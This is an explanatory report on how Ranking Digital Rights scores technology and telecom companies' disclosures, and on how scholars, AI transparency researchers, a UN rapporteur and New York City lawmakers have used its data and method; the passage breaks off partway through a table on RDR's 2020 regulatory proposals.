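# How scholars, journalists and policymakers use Ranking Digital Rights data and reports

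## What Ranking Digital Rights publishes and how a score is calculated

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit research initiative that grades large technology and telecommunications companies on what they tell the public about their policies on freedom of expression and privacy. Its main publication is a ranking, first called the Corporate Accountability Index and now the RDR Index. Researchers read a company's published documents, such as its privacy policy, terms of service and human rights policy, and answer more than 300 fixed questions about them. RDR turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and publishes the questions, answers and scores so that others can check or reuse them. RDR takes no money from the companies it ranks, according to its *Who We Are*.

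The questions draw mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which governments have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. They also draw on the principles of the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies, civil society groups, investors and academics agree on how to handle government demands for censorship or user data. RDR assumes that publicly ranking companies against their competitors gives them a reason to improve.

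Rebecca MacKinnon, author of *Consent of the Networked*, founded RDR in 2013, and it spent its first decade inside New America, a Washington think tank. On 1 January 2024 it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses 2,000 companies on their part in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In April 2026 it became an independent initiative under the fiscal sponsorship of Superbloom Design, an established non-profit that lends RDR its legal and financial standing. The staff give autonomy as the reason for this latest move in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, which also names the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable as co-leader of the main research.

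### The editions

The list of companies grew from 16 to 26 over the first five editions (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020). It has stayed at 26 since, divided into two groups.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators (scored topics) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 (8 internet, 8 telecom) | 31 | First edition |
| 2017 | 22 (12 internet and mobile, 10 telecom) | 35 | Mobile operating systems added |
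| 2018 | 22 | 35 | Same method and companies as 2017 |
| 2019 | 24 (12 and 12) | 35 | Deutsche Telekom and Telenor added; two indicators revised |
| 2020 | 26 (14 platforms, 12 telecom) | 58 | Amazon and Alibaba added; new indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms |
| 2022 | 14 platforms; 12 telecom | 58 | Two separate Scorecards |
| 2025, Big Tech Edition | 14 platforms | 58 | ByteDance in, Yahoo out |
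| 2026, Telco Giants Edition | 12 telecom | 58 | First telecom ranking since 2022 |

RDR counts the two Scorecards of 2022 as its sixth edition and the 2025 and 2026 rankings as its seventh. An edition's release year can differ from the year in its title. For example, RDR scheduled the 2020 edition for early 2021, according to its *Methodology Development*. RDR does not choose companies by size alone. Yahoo had scored comparatively well, but RDR dropped it in 2025 because its private-equity ownership did not fit the World Benchmarking Alliance's selection criteria, according to RDR's *Executive Summary* (2025).

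RDR split its index into platform and telecom editions because its data was hard to reuse. By 2020 it was asking more than 300 questions about 26 companies, many of them once for each service, which produced hundreds of thousands of data points. Campaigners, investors, journalists and policymakers told RDR that they trusted the data but struggled to find what they needed in it. Ranking Digital Rights' *The new shape of the RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2022) calls this "the RDR paradox". It argues that two smaller publications would be easier to digest and would free staff from a production cycle that consumed most of a year's resources. Separate rankings would also leave room for problems specific to telecom operators, which can shut down a network on a government's order and draw less press attention than platforms.

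### From a single answer to a total

The smallest unit of the Index is the element, a single question that a researcher answers from a company's published documents. Several elements make up an indicator, which covers one topic, such as whether a company explains how it shares user information. The 58 indicators fall into three categories: 11 on governance, 24 on freedom of expression and information, and 23 on privacy. Some indicators apply only to platforms or only to telecom operators.

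Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*, the current statement of the method, allows five answers to an element:

| Answer | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company's disclosure meets the requirement | 100 |
| Partial | It meets some of the requirement, or is not comprehensive enough | 50 |
| No | The company has published something relevant, but not what the element asks for | 0 |
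| No disclosure found | Researchers found nothing on the company's website | 0 |
| N/A | The element does not apply to the company or service | Left out |

The calculation then runs upwards.

1. Researchers answer each element at the levels where it applies: the parent company, the national operating company (for telecom operators) and each service, such as Gmail or YouTube.
2. The points for the applicable elements average out to an indicator score. Where RDR scores several services, each counts equally.
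3. The indicators within a category average out to the category score.
4. The total is the average across all the indicators, whichever category they belong to.

Because of the last step, governance counts for less in the total than either of the other categories, as it has less than half as many indicators. The total is therefore not the plain average of the three category scores. In World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, for instance, Meta scores 64 for governance, 38 for freedom of expression and 46 for privacy. These average 49.3, but Meta's total is 47. The weights differ slightly between companies because indicators that don't apply to a company are left out.

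The points have not changed since at least 2017, but the description of the total has. Ranking Digital Rights' *Index methodology and scoring* (2017) refers to a "cumulative score" across the categories and sets out which corporate levels count for each governance indicator. From the published 2020 edition onwards, RDR describes the total as an average across all indicators. Anyone recalculating an old total from the raw data should therefore start from the method document for the same edition.

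Suppose an invented company is scored on an index of five indicators instead of 58. One of the five, G1 on policy commitments, is real and comes from Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020). It has three elements, which cover an explicit commitment to human rights including freedom of expression, an explicit commitment to human rights including privacy, and a commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithmic systems. The company has a clear policy on the first two and a vague paragraph on the third. Its results are yes, yes and partial, so it scores (100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83.3 on G1. If it published nothing on algorithms, it would score 66.7. If the third element did not apply, RDR would divide by two instead of three, and the score would be 100.

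| Invented indicator scores | Service A | Service B | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: G1 | company level | company level | 83.3 |
| Freedom of expression, first | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Freedom of expression, second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy, first | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Privacy, second | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The category scores are 83.3, 25 and 50. The total is (83.3 + 50 + 0 + 75 + 25) / 5 = 46.7, about six points below the average of the three category scores (52.8).

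The first step requires judgement, mostly in deciding what counts as partial. RDR tries to control that judgement with a seven-step review. One team collects documents and proposes answers, a second team checks them, and RDR's staff settle disagreements and compare answers across companies. Each company then sees its preliminary results and can object, but RDR will change a score only if the company points to a public document that supports the change. The staff then compare answers across companies again before calculating the final scores.

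### Downloads, licences and three kinds of use

Users can download the method documents and raw data for every edition from an online archive, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Past assessments*. The 2025 edition also has a Data Explorer for browsing results and "lenses" that group the indicators by theme, such as government demands or targeted advertising.

Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR Adaptations* places the methodology and indicators under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, and the 2020 method document carries the same notice on its cover. Anyone may copy, translate, alter and republish the indicators without asking permission, for profit or not, provided that they credit RDR, link to the licence and mark their changes.

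The terms for reusing the data are less specific. RDR calls it an "open dataset". HIIG's *Ranking Digital Rights*, a project page at a Berlin research institute, says the methodology has a Creative Commons licence and describes the raw data as "available for others to adapt or present in different ways". That is an invitation to analyse and republish the data, but it does not name a licence, and the notice on the method document does not by itself cover the spreadsheets. The lack of a named licence matters little to someone who quotes a score or runs a statistical test, because copyright does not generally protect individual facts. It matters more to someone who wants to republish the whole dataset, especially in the European Union, where a separate database right can apply. Such a user would do well to ask RDR first, and to credit it in any case.

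Wikirate republishes RDR results for 2015 to 2022 in *Ranking Digital Rights Scores and Ranks*. Its list of years includes 2016, when RDR issued no edition, so researchers using this data should first match each year to an edition.

People reuse this material in three ways:

- Citation: a writer quotes or refers to an RDR finding.
- Data use: an analyst works with RDR's scores or element-level answers to produce a new result.
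- Method use: a researcher applies RDR's indicators, often in adapted form, to other companies.

Citing RDR, using its data and using its method are evidence of different things. A citation may show only that RDR was a convenient authority. Using the data depends on the scores being good enough to measure something. Researchers can also use the method without the scores, as the Digital Equity Lab did in 2018 when it studied internet providers in New York City and collected its own evidence.

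### What the scores can and cannot support

An RDR score is based on what a company publishes about its policies and doesn't measure how the company behaves. RDR states in its *RDR FAQ*, written for the first edition, that it "does not track the implementation of stated policies" and leaves that work to researchers who test services and investigate companies. A company may earn full points for publishing an excellent procedure for resisting unlawful government demands and then ignore it, while another that routinely resists such demands may earn zero because it publishes nothing about doing so. A writer who reports that one company protects privacy better than another because it scored higher is therefore claiming something that RDR did not measure.

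Some elements reward the substance of a policy as well as its clarity. For example, RDR expects companies to turn off targeted advertising by default, so a company that openly says it turns it on by default does not meet that expectation. Even for these elements, RDR uses what the company has published as evidence.

Three further rules limit what a score covers. RDR generally assesses the policies that apply in a company's home market, so Meta's privacy score reflects its policy for users in the United States and may not describe the policy in Kenya or Brazil. RDR also makes no allowance for national law. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* explains that a company loses points for not disclosing information even when its government is the reason, although the written analysis discusses the legal setting. Finally, each edition has a cutoff date. X, formerly Twitter, got no credit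 in the 2025 edition for a transparency report (an account of government demands and of content it had restricted) that it published in September 2024, a month after the cutoff.

Comparing total scores across years can also be misleading. If RDR adds indicators on which companies disclose little, totals fall even when no company has changed its policies. Suppose a company averages 60 across 35 indicators, and RDR adds 23 more on which it averages 10. The new total is (35 × 60 + 23 × 10) / 58, or about 40.

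Something similar happened in 2020, when the number of indicators rose from 35 to 58. Most companies' totals fell, and Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020) attributes this to the new method, particularly its standards on algorithms and targeted advertising. Previous leaders lost the most, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the telecom operators AT&T, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone. In a chart of telecom totals from 2019 to 2020, several of the more transparent operators would therefore seem to get worse, while Etisalat and Axiata, which disclosed much less, would rise.

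RDR created some of the 23 extra indicators by splitting old ones into "families" (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020). It split the indicator on human rights due diligence into five. It also split the one on outside requests to restrict content into two, because companies disclosed more about government demands than about private requests and the combined score hid the difference. RDR describes these as structural changes that do not alter its standards. But because every indicator has equal weight, a topic with two indicators counts twice as much toward the total as a topic with one.

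Subtracting one year's published total from another's can misstate how much a company changed, even when the indicators stay the same. RDR used the same indicators in 2025 as in 2022, but it re-evaluated a small number of the 2022 answers under refined criteria, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). In the 2026 telecom edition, Telefónica's published total stayed the same although its disclosure had declined since 2022, because RDR had also revised its assessment of older disclosures and the two changes cancelled out, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Ranks are even less stable, because a company can move up or down when another joins or leaves the list.

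The 2017 and 2018 editions are the easiest pair to compare because they used the same method and covered the same 22 companies. For other pairs, it is better to follow the approach RDR took for its 2025 chart of score changes. RDR compared the editions element by element, used only questions that appeared in both, and corrected earlier answers that it had since revised.

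## Scholarly tests of the Index and its use in measuring AI developers

*From Statistics to Stories* (2024, first published online in 2022), by Lauren Kogen of Temple University, uses interviews with companies and campaigners to examine part of RDR's assumption that ranking companies makes them improve. Two other scholars have compared the Index with six other rankings of internet freedom. A team led from Stanford University later cited Kogen's study to support its own index of AI developers, and drew a firmer conclusion from it than she did.

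### Evidence that companies changed their disclosures

Kogen's article grew out of a midterm evaluation of RDR in 2018, when the Index covered 22 companies. The US State Department, one of RDR's funders, required the evaluation and supported the research. Kogen read RDR's internal documents, including proposals and monitoring plans, and held confidential interviews with companies and civil society groups. She later reanalysed the transcripts for the article, asking somewhat different questions.

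Fifteen of the 22 companies had discussed their preliminary results with RDR, and 11 agreed to an interview with Kogen. She also interviewed someone from a company that RDR did not rank. Eight of these 12 corporate interviewees told her they had changed their disclosures to match RDR's recommendations.

Kogen concludes that companies care about their scores and that the Index has had at least a limited effect on what they publish. She adds that "the extent of that impact is unclear" and that she does not try to measure it in the article. Her caution is justified because the eight, though two thirds of her interviewees, would represent only about a third of the 22 ranked companies even if all eight came from companies on that list. Companies that agreed to an interview were probably also more engaged with RDR than those that did not.

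Interviews can't establish what the companies would have done without the Index, either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and led many companies to rewrite their privacy policies. A manager might sincerely credit RDR for a change that the law would have required anyway. All eight statements concern disclosure, so they don't show whether the companies treated their users any differently.

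### Why campaigners made little use of the data

Kogen interviewed representatives of 14 civil society organisations, nine in the United States and five elsewhere, for about 45 minutes each. She wanted to know whether an index could help campaigners get their concerns into the news. She concludes that it can offer them three things, which she also explains for a general audience in Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*.

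Journalists prefer sources they regard as objective, and campaigners openly take sides. A score produced by a published method gives campaigners legitimate information that does not depend on their own word. The interviews support this fairly well. Interviewees valued RDR's rigour and its reliance on public documents, and some who had used the data with companies said it strengthened their case.

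Newsworthy information is evidence of wrongdoing that a newsroom might want but can't afford to gather itself. Kogen has less evidence on this point, because she didn't interview journalists or track press coverage. Her interviewees saw potential stories in the rankings but thought RDR was failing to bring them out. They asked for more eye-catching headlines, comparisons of the best and worst companies, and stories tailored to their own causes, such as children's rights or data breaches.

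The third resource is flexible information, meaning data that different groups can combine to tell different stories. A group that promotes democracy, for example, might use the scores to show that a company's policies worsened as it grew closer to an authoritarian government.

The difficulty was the amount of data that flexibility requires. By Kogen's count, each edition contained more than 10,000 data points even before the 2020 expansion. Seven of the 14 organisations knew the Index and considered it highly relevant, but had used its data only superficially. Five were already using it as evidence of corporate failings or thought they probably would.

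RDR helped compile the list of organisations that Kogen approached, so her sample may lean towards groups friendly to RDR. That would make the low use more revealing, since groups with no connection to RDR would probably use the data even less.

Kogen concludes that interviewees made little use of the data because it overwhelmed them, but this is partly inference. Several said that there was a lot of data and asked RDR to break it down, but many couldn't say why they had not used it more. Some may also have had little need for the data but been too polite to tell an evaluator.

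Most interviewees wanted RDR to write the stories for them. Kogen thinks this is unrealistic, because RDR is small and can't predict which story a campaign will need. She recommends training campaigners instead. In her view they rarely need statistics and can take one indicator, such as whether a company tells users when its terms change, and see which companies do best and worst on it. RDR planned to offer such training through a new Research Lab, according to Ranking Digital Rights, and its decision to split the Index in 2022 responded to the same complaint.

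Kogen also warns that the Index could give legitimacy to companies that are open about harmful practices. RDR asks whether a platform tells users when it removes their content and why, but does not judge what the platform should remove. A company could therefore score well on these questions while leaving hate speech online. Kogen understands why RDR avoids ruling on content, since it would be accused of bias. But she argues that rewarding companies for notifying users, rather than for the rules they enforce, is also a value judgement. She also notes that RDR draws on the principles of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google and Facebook, both of which RDR ranks.

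### How rankings shape the meaning of internet freedom

In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) focus on the choice of what to reward and do not check whether any ranking is accurate. They treat rankings as "public performances", a term from earlier research on how organisations present their results through launch events, charts, press releases and stories of winners and losers. If journalists and officials come to rely on a ranking, its indicators start to influence what people understand by internet freedom.

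Lokot and Wijermars began with more than 15 projects that tracked internet freedom between 2002 and 2020. They kept the seven that published regularly, scored or labelled governments or companies, and made recommendations. They then recorded what each organisation offered on its public website, including its data, methods and advocacy material. Three rankings received a closer look:

| Ranking | Publisher | Who it assesses | Method published? | Data published? |
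|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom on the Net | Freedom House | Countries | Yes | For some years |
| Enemies of the Internet | Reporters Without Borders | Countries at first, later also companies and state agencies | No | No |
| Corporate Accountability Index | RDR | Companies | Yes | For every edition |

Early rankings mostly treated authoritarian governments as the threat to internet freedom. Lokot and Wijermars describe how rankings gradually began to examine democracies and companies as well, and RDR is one of their main examples. They also find that RDR defines internet freedom more narrowly than Freedom House does, by tying it to human rights standards for companies.

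RDR also stands out for dealing directly with the companies it ranks. Most ranking organisations act as a "referee", judging performance and leaving others to apply pressure. Lokot and Wijermars think RDR is closer to a "coach", because it discusses results with companies and recommends specific improvements. They add that organisations that coach those they rank usually do so for money, whereas RDR has no commercial interest in coaching.

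This helps explain what the companies told Kogen. Someone who changes a disclosure after a discussion with RDR may be responding to advice as much as to the embarrassment of a low rank. A ranking published without that contact might have less effect.

Lokot and Wijermars are more critical of the field as a whole. They argue that even the newer rankings start from a Western idea of individual liberty and so give more attention to civil and political rights than to social and economic ones. RDR's focus on expression and privacy fits that description. They also note that organisations publicise rises and falls in the rankings even though changes in method make comparison over time difficult. They credit RDR with documenting its changes and acknowledging this limit.

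The evidence comes from websites, so it shows how RDR presents its ranking but not whether officials or the public have adopted RDR's view of internet freedom. The article also needs some care as a source of basic facts, because its overview table gives eight companies for the 2015 edition while its text gives the correct figure of 16.

A footnote states that Lokot contributed research to the Index from 2017 to 2021 and to Freedom on the Net from 2012 to 2016, and Ranking Digital Rights lists her in its network of researchers. Her work on the Index covers several of the editions that the article assesses, but the article's formal statement on competing interests declares none that influenced the text. Both rankings are assessed more favourably than Enemies of the Internet. That contrast rests mostly on whether an organisation published its methods and data, which anyone can check, but the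 description of RDR as a disinterested coach is more a matter of judgement.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index takes from RDR

Foundation models are large AI models that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many purposes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, on how much they disclose. The average score was 37 out of 100.

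The design resembles RDR's in several ways:

| | RDR Index (2020 edition) | Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A company and its services | A developer and its flagship model |
| Indicators | 58 | 100 |
| Main answers | Yes, partial or no | One point or none |
| Evidence | Published documents | Publicly available information |
| Company's right to object | Before publication | Before publication |

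Many corporate rankings score public disclosures against a fixed list, so the resemblance does not prove that one team copied the other. In their introduction, Bommasani and colleagues name RDR's Corporate Accountability Index and the UN's Human Development Index as "iconic examples" of the method. In a footnote, they point to a scorecard that RDR was then planning for generative AI services, the products built on top of foundation models.

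Neither mention is a use of RDR's method. The introduction credits earlier research on AI documentation, data labour and platform transparency for the indicators, but not RDR. The last 35 indicators, which cover terms of service, user data, appeals and government requests, are the closest to RDR's subject matter, but their references include no RDR publication. The 2023 paper is therefore good evidence that RDR had become a recognised model of a corporate index, but weak evidence that RDR shaped the questions for AI developers.

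The AI index is also more exposed to the danger that Kogen describes. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer would earn the point on wages by disclosing that it pays data workers one cent an hour, while a developer that pays $20 but does not disclose it would not earn the point. A developer can even earn a point by stating that it does not enforce its usage policy. Some of RDR's elements, such as those on targeted advertising, are stricter because they also reward a policy's substance.

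In the follow-up, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that it is "notoriously difficult" to establish why a company changes its behaviour, but cite Kogen's study of RDR as a rare demonstration that an index can have an impact. They report that she examined the 2018 Index, which ranked 26 companies, and concluded that RDR had "clear influence".

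Both details differ from Kogen's account. RDR ranked 22 companies at the time of her evaluation. The figure of 26 probably comes from the opening of her article, which gives the size of the Index at the time of writing. Kogen uses the word "clearly" about companies wanting good scores. She reports evidence that the Index influenced their policies and disclosures, but calls the extent of that influence unclear. The 2024 summary therefore makes the case for RDR's impact seem stronger than it is.

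Bommasani and colleagues have better evidence from their own index. In 2024 they asked developers to report on each indicator instead of searching for public information themselves. Fourteen developers took part, and each released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Because they released it as part of the scoring process, these disclosures are much easier to link to the index than the changes that companies described to Kogen. The new information added 14.2 points to the average score, which rose from 37 to 58. The rest of the rise could reflect the change in method, the different mix of companies or disclosures made between the two editions.

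Much of the gain did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.69 across 13 companies. The two averages are not directly comparable because the team had rewritten most of the indicators and changed the list of companies. RDR's totals before and after 2020 are similarly hard to compare. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years fell. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

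Wan and colleagues present their method as a revision of the two earlier editions, so any influence from RDR is at best indirect. Their results are still relevant to RDR's assumption that companies compete for a better rank. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. If that is also true of the companies RDR ranks, its rankings would mainly push the worst performers to improve, and would have less effect once those companies had moved away from the bottom.

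Whether other ratings of AI companies draw on RDR is less clear.

### Statistical studies and local adaptations

None of this research analyses RDR's scores. Kogen relied on interviews and internal documents, Lokot and Wijermars relied on websites, and the AI researchers collected their own scores. Statistical studies of the RDR dataset are hard to find, and none has surfaced that tests, for example, whether the scores predict how companies respond to government demands.

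Research on facial recognition offers a model for such a study. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 audit that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in three companies' systems. When researchers repeated the audit a year later, those three systems had improved considerably, while two systems that the first audit had not covered showed differences as large as the original ones. This suggests that the audit contributed to the improvement, because an industry-wide improvement would have shown up in all five systems.

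RDR's data would allow a similar comparison. Deutsche Telekom and Telenor joined the Index in 2019, so a researcher could compare their first scores with those of operators that RDR had ranked since 2017. With only two newcomers, the result would be suggestive at best.

Another useful test would measure how often two people give the same answer to an RDR question. The AI index publishes this rate. Its paired scorers agreed on 85.2% of items in 2023 and, according to Wan and colleagues, on 89.4% in 2025. Agreement might be lower for RDR, because its researchers must also decide what counts as "partial".

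RDR says it also offers guidance to organisations that want to apply its standards to issues in their own countries and regions. Such an adaptation shows that a group found RDR's questions useful, but it does not test whether RDR's scores are accurate.

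## Citations in UN reports and uses in lawmaking

David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, cited RDR's work in reports to the Human Rights Council in 2017 and 2018. In New York City, researchers applied RDR's method to local internet providers, and an official in the mayor's technology office credits the results with encouraging a privacy bill. RDR has also used its research to argue for new laws, most directly in two 2020 reports on social media.

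### From RDR's submissions to David Kaye's reports

A UN Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on a right or theme. A rapporteur's recommendations do not bind governments or companies. In 2016 Kaye began a series of studies on how private companies affect freedom of expression online, and he invited written evidence for them. RDR sent him submissions in January 2016, November 2016 and December 2017, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Publications*.

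The first submission drew on the 2015 Index. Only six of the 16 ranked companies had published a transparency report on freedom of expression, and several had clearer internal oversight of privacy than of expression, according to *RDR’s Comments to the UN on the ICT Sector’s Role*.

RDR's second submission contributed to a study of the companies that run telecom networks and sell internet access. Freedex's *Submissions Received*, a list on Kaye's website, includes RDR among 22 contributors from civil society, academia and elsewhere. *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2017) cites RDR in two of its 118 footnotes. The third submission concerned how platforms moderate what users post. *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018) cites RDR in five of its 143 footnotes.

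| Report and paragraph | Claim for which Kaye cites RDR | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, para. 56 | Membership of industry human rights initiatives goes with better human rights performance | RDR's submission |
| 2017, para. 72 | Companies should disclose their data retention, network management, and trade in filtering and interception technology | RDR's submission |
| 2018, para. 23 | Companies do not consistently disclose how they respond to government requests | 2017 Index report |
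| 2018, para. 40 | Companies disclose least about how they make and carry out private rules | RDR's submission |
| 2018, para. 40 | Companies disclose very little about removals that private parties request under the terms of service | RDR's submission |
| 2018, para. 40 | Users, officials and campaigners find the enforcement of those terms unpredictable | Submissions from RDR and five other groups |
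| 2018, para. 53 | It is unclear whether companies assess the risks that their own rules pose to free expression | RDR's submission and the UN Guiding Principles |

Only one of the seven footnotes cites the Index itself. Kaye relies mostly on RDR's own summary of its findings. He reproduces no scores or ranks in either report and does not analyze the data anew.

Ranking Digital Rights' *UN Human Rights Council report on platform content regulation* describes the 2018 citations and states that Kaye called the RDR Index "the leading review of Internet transparency". The phrase appears in paragraph 40 of the UN text. Kaye doesn't name the Index there, but his footnote cites page 4 of RDR's submission, which presented findings from the 2017 Index, so he almost certainly meant the Index. RDR's claim is fair, but Kaye uses the phrase in passing and doesn't compare the Index with other reviews or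 explain why he considers it the leading one.

In one of the 2017 citations, Kaye claims more than RDR's data can support. He writes that membership of bodies such as the Global Network Initiative "coincides with companies' human rights performance". RDR's *UN expert says companies must do more to advance freedom of expression* describes the same finding more narrowly, as a link between membership and "institutional commitments". RDR's scores are based on what companies disclose, so they cannot establish that members treat their users better.

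Even the narrower finding calls for caution, because it came from the small 2015 edition and RDR's questions draw partly on the Global Network Initiative's own principles. Members would naturally score well on commitments they made by joining. RDR reports that the link was stronger in the 2017 edition, which covered more companies, but a larger sample does not remove the overlap between RDR's questions and the initiative's principles.

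### Evidence that Kaye left in the annexes

Kaye's team summarised some of RDR's most specific evidence in an annex, the UN Human Rights Council's *Supplementary Materials Accompanying Annual Report A/HRC/35/22* (2017), rather than in the main reports. RDR had found that fewer than half of the telecom and internet providers it examined disclosed whether they told users about restrictions on access. Even fewer explained how they handled orders to shut down a network. The main report discusses shutdowns at length but does not use either finding.

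The annex also sets out the five things RDR looked for in a company's complaints procedure:

- how the company receives complaints
- which kinds of complaint it will answer
- how it responds to them
- how many it receives
- evidence that it does respond, including examples of outcomes

Bharti Airtel, an Indian operator, scored highest on this part of the Index, mainly because Indian regulation required such procedures. This result is useful to lawmakers because it suggests that regulation can produce disclosure where competition for a better rank has not. In the main report's discussion of remedies, however, Kaye cites an industry group and a plan by the campaign group Access Now, but not RDR.

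Kaye's team states in the annex that it neither endorses nor rejects the evidence it summarises. Anyone quoting an RDR finding that appears only there should therefore present it as something RDR told the UN, not as a conclusion of the Special Rapporteur.

### Whether the recommendations depend on RDR

Kaye does not cite RDR in the closing recommendations of either report, but this proves little because those sections contain only one footnote in 2017 and none in 2018. The evidence for each recommendation in the body of the report is a better test of whether RDR informed it.

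In 2017, Kaye advised companies to draw on outside experts when they assess risks to human rights, and he repeated the advice in his conclusions. The only footnote in his paragraph on outside expertise cites RDR's finding about membership of industry initiatives. But his advice does not depend on that finding, because he also argues that no company has all the knowledge such an assessment requires.

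The 2018 report links RDR more closely to a recommendation. Kaye cites RDR for the point that companies might not assess how their own content rules affect free expression, and in the next sentence he tells them to set clear criteria for when they will. For the list of activities that should trigger an assessment, he refers to his own 2017 report rather than to RDR.

In 2018 Kaye also called for "radically different approaches to transparency", from how companies write their rules to how they apply them. RDR had found disclosure weakest at these same two stages. But other groups, including WITNESS, OBSERVACOM and ARTICLE 19, also criticised platforms for explaining too little about how they restrict content, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of submission received in preparation of the Report* (2018). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group,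 said Kaye's passage on transparency echoed both its own research and RDR's submission.

Kaye gave governments similar advice, recommending that they publish detailed reports on the demands they make of platforms. RDR had asked for this in its December 2017 submission. The idea had also come up at an expert meeting that Kaye co-organised in October 2016. Rebecca MacKinnon attended, but the published summary does not attribute remarks to individuals, so it is impossible to tell whether the idea was hers.

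RDR has pointed out that Kaye's advice to governments overlaps with the recommendations in its 2018 Index. Kaye could not have drawn on the published Index, because his report is dated 6 April 2018 and RDR released the Index on 25 April. The earlier submission could have influenced him, but the overlap is not evidence that it did.

ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, appears to have shaped the text more than RDR did. Kaye cites its work when he discusses an independent "social media council" that would hear users' complaints. He calls the council one of the best ideas of its kind, and his final recommendations urge companies to make industry-wide bodies like it a top priority. No proposal that he credits to RDR is taken up in the recommendations in this way.

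RDR gave Kaye a basis for general claims about the industry. A campaign group can document cases in which a platform removed a post without explanation, but to claim that companies disclose less about their own rules than about anything else, someone has to ask many companies the same questions. Without RDR, Kaye could still have recommended more transparency, but with weaker evidence that the problem was so widespread.

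### A study and a privacy bill in New York City

In March 2018 the Digital Equity Lab at the New School in New York published a study that used the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) method to evaluate the privacy policies of 11 major internet service providers in the city. The researchers concluded that customers had too little information to make informed choices about privacy risks, according to RDR's *NYC internet service providers’ privacy policies offer users little information* (2018).

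RDR ranked only ten telecom operators worldwide that year, so its own scores could not have compared the providers available to New Yorkers. Like the Index, the study assessed published policies rather than conduct.

Six months later, a bill on broadband privacy went before the City Council at the request of Mayor Bill de Blasio. The bill, Int. 1101, applied to cable broadband providers. NYCLU's *Letter to NYC City Council on Broadband Privacy Bill*, from the New York Civil Liberties Union, describes its main requirements:

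- Providers would need a customer's consent before collecting, using or disclosing personal information.
- Customers could see the data a provider held on them and have it deleted.
- Providers would have to report regularly and give timely notice of data breaches.
- Customers and the city would have ways to hold providers accountable for violations.

The bill would also have barred providers from refusing service to people who withheld consent, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*. Without that protection, a household with little choice of provider could have to accept data collection to keep its connection.

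The evidence for RDR's influence is stronger here than at the UN because it includes a statement from the administration that requested the bill. Samantha Grassle, a senior manager in the Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer, credited RDR with giving the researchers a sound approach and said the resulting information provided "evidence and encouragement for legislation". However, her statement appears among the endorsements on RDR's own website, and she does not connect the study to any particular clause. RDR claims only that the study informed the bill "in part".

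The bill's content could also have come from Seattle's cable privacy rules. Pacific Standard's *How Local Legislatures Are Fighting for Better Broadband Privacy* explains that Seattle adopted them in 2017, the first US city to do so. They already required providers to obtain consent before collecting or disclosing several kinds of information, including browsing habits. New York's bill covered only cable companies because cities typically have authority over cable franchises but not over other internet providers. Its drafters could therefore have arrived at both its central requirement and its scope without a study of privacy policies.

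The study's evidence that privacy policies are uninformative also supports requiring companies to explain their data practices more directly than it supports a rule on consent, which restricts what companies may do with data however clearly they describe it. Most plausibly, the study gave the mayor's office local evidence that New Yorkers needed protection, while the form of that protection was based more on Seattle's example.

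The bill appears to have stalled. On 10 December, three months after it was introduced, Consumer Reports (2018) was still asking the council to hold a hearing. It cited its own survey, in which 92% of Americans thought companies should get permission before sharing or selling their online data. RDR's account of its impact, which covers events up to the 2020 Index, describes the bill only as introduced and keeps Grassle's words "if enacted". RDR would have had good reason to report the bill's passage, so it had probably not passed by then, but the final outcome is unclear.

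### RDR's own case for regulating platforms

RDR's advice to lawmakers became more ambitious between 2018 and 2020. In the 2018 Index, it asked governments to reform laws that prevent companies from being open about censorship and surveillance demands, to publish their own figures on those demands, and to ensure that users can obtain a remedy when companies or governments violate their rights. Most of these requests concerned topics that RDR already scored. By 2020, it was asking the US Congress to regulate how social media companies make money.

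RDR set out the argument in two reports. Nathalie Maréchal and Ellery Biddle published *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model* in March 2020. Maréchal, MacKinnon and Jessica Dheere published *Getting to the Source of Infodemics* that May.

They start from the data that platforms collect to sell targeted advertising. Algorithms use this data to make assumptions about each user, and those assumptions determine which posts and advertisements the user sees. Such targeting can lead to discrimination and can spread misinformation and harmful speech to more people. If that is right, removing individual posts leaves the cause in place, while regulating data and advertising would address it without requiring the government to decide which opinions people may express.

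The May report draws on five years of research for the Index and recommends three areas for action by Congress. RDR's data supports each of them only up to a point:

| Proposal | What RDR's data can help to establish | What requires other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability for online advertising, starting with political advertisements | Whether companies explain their policies | Whether targeted advertisements mislead or harm people |
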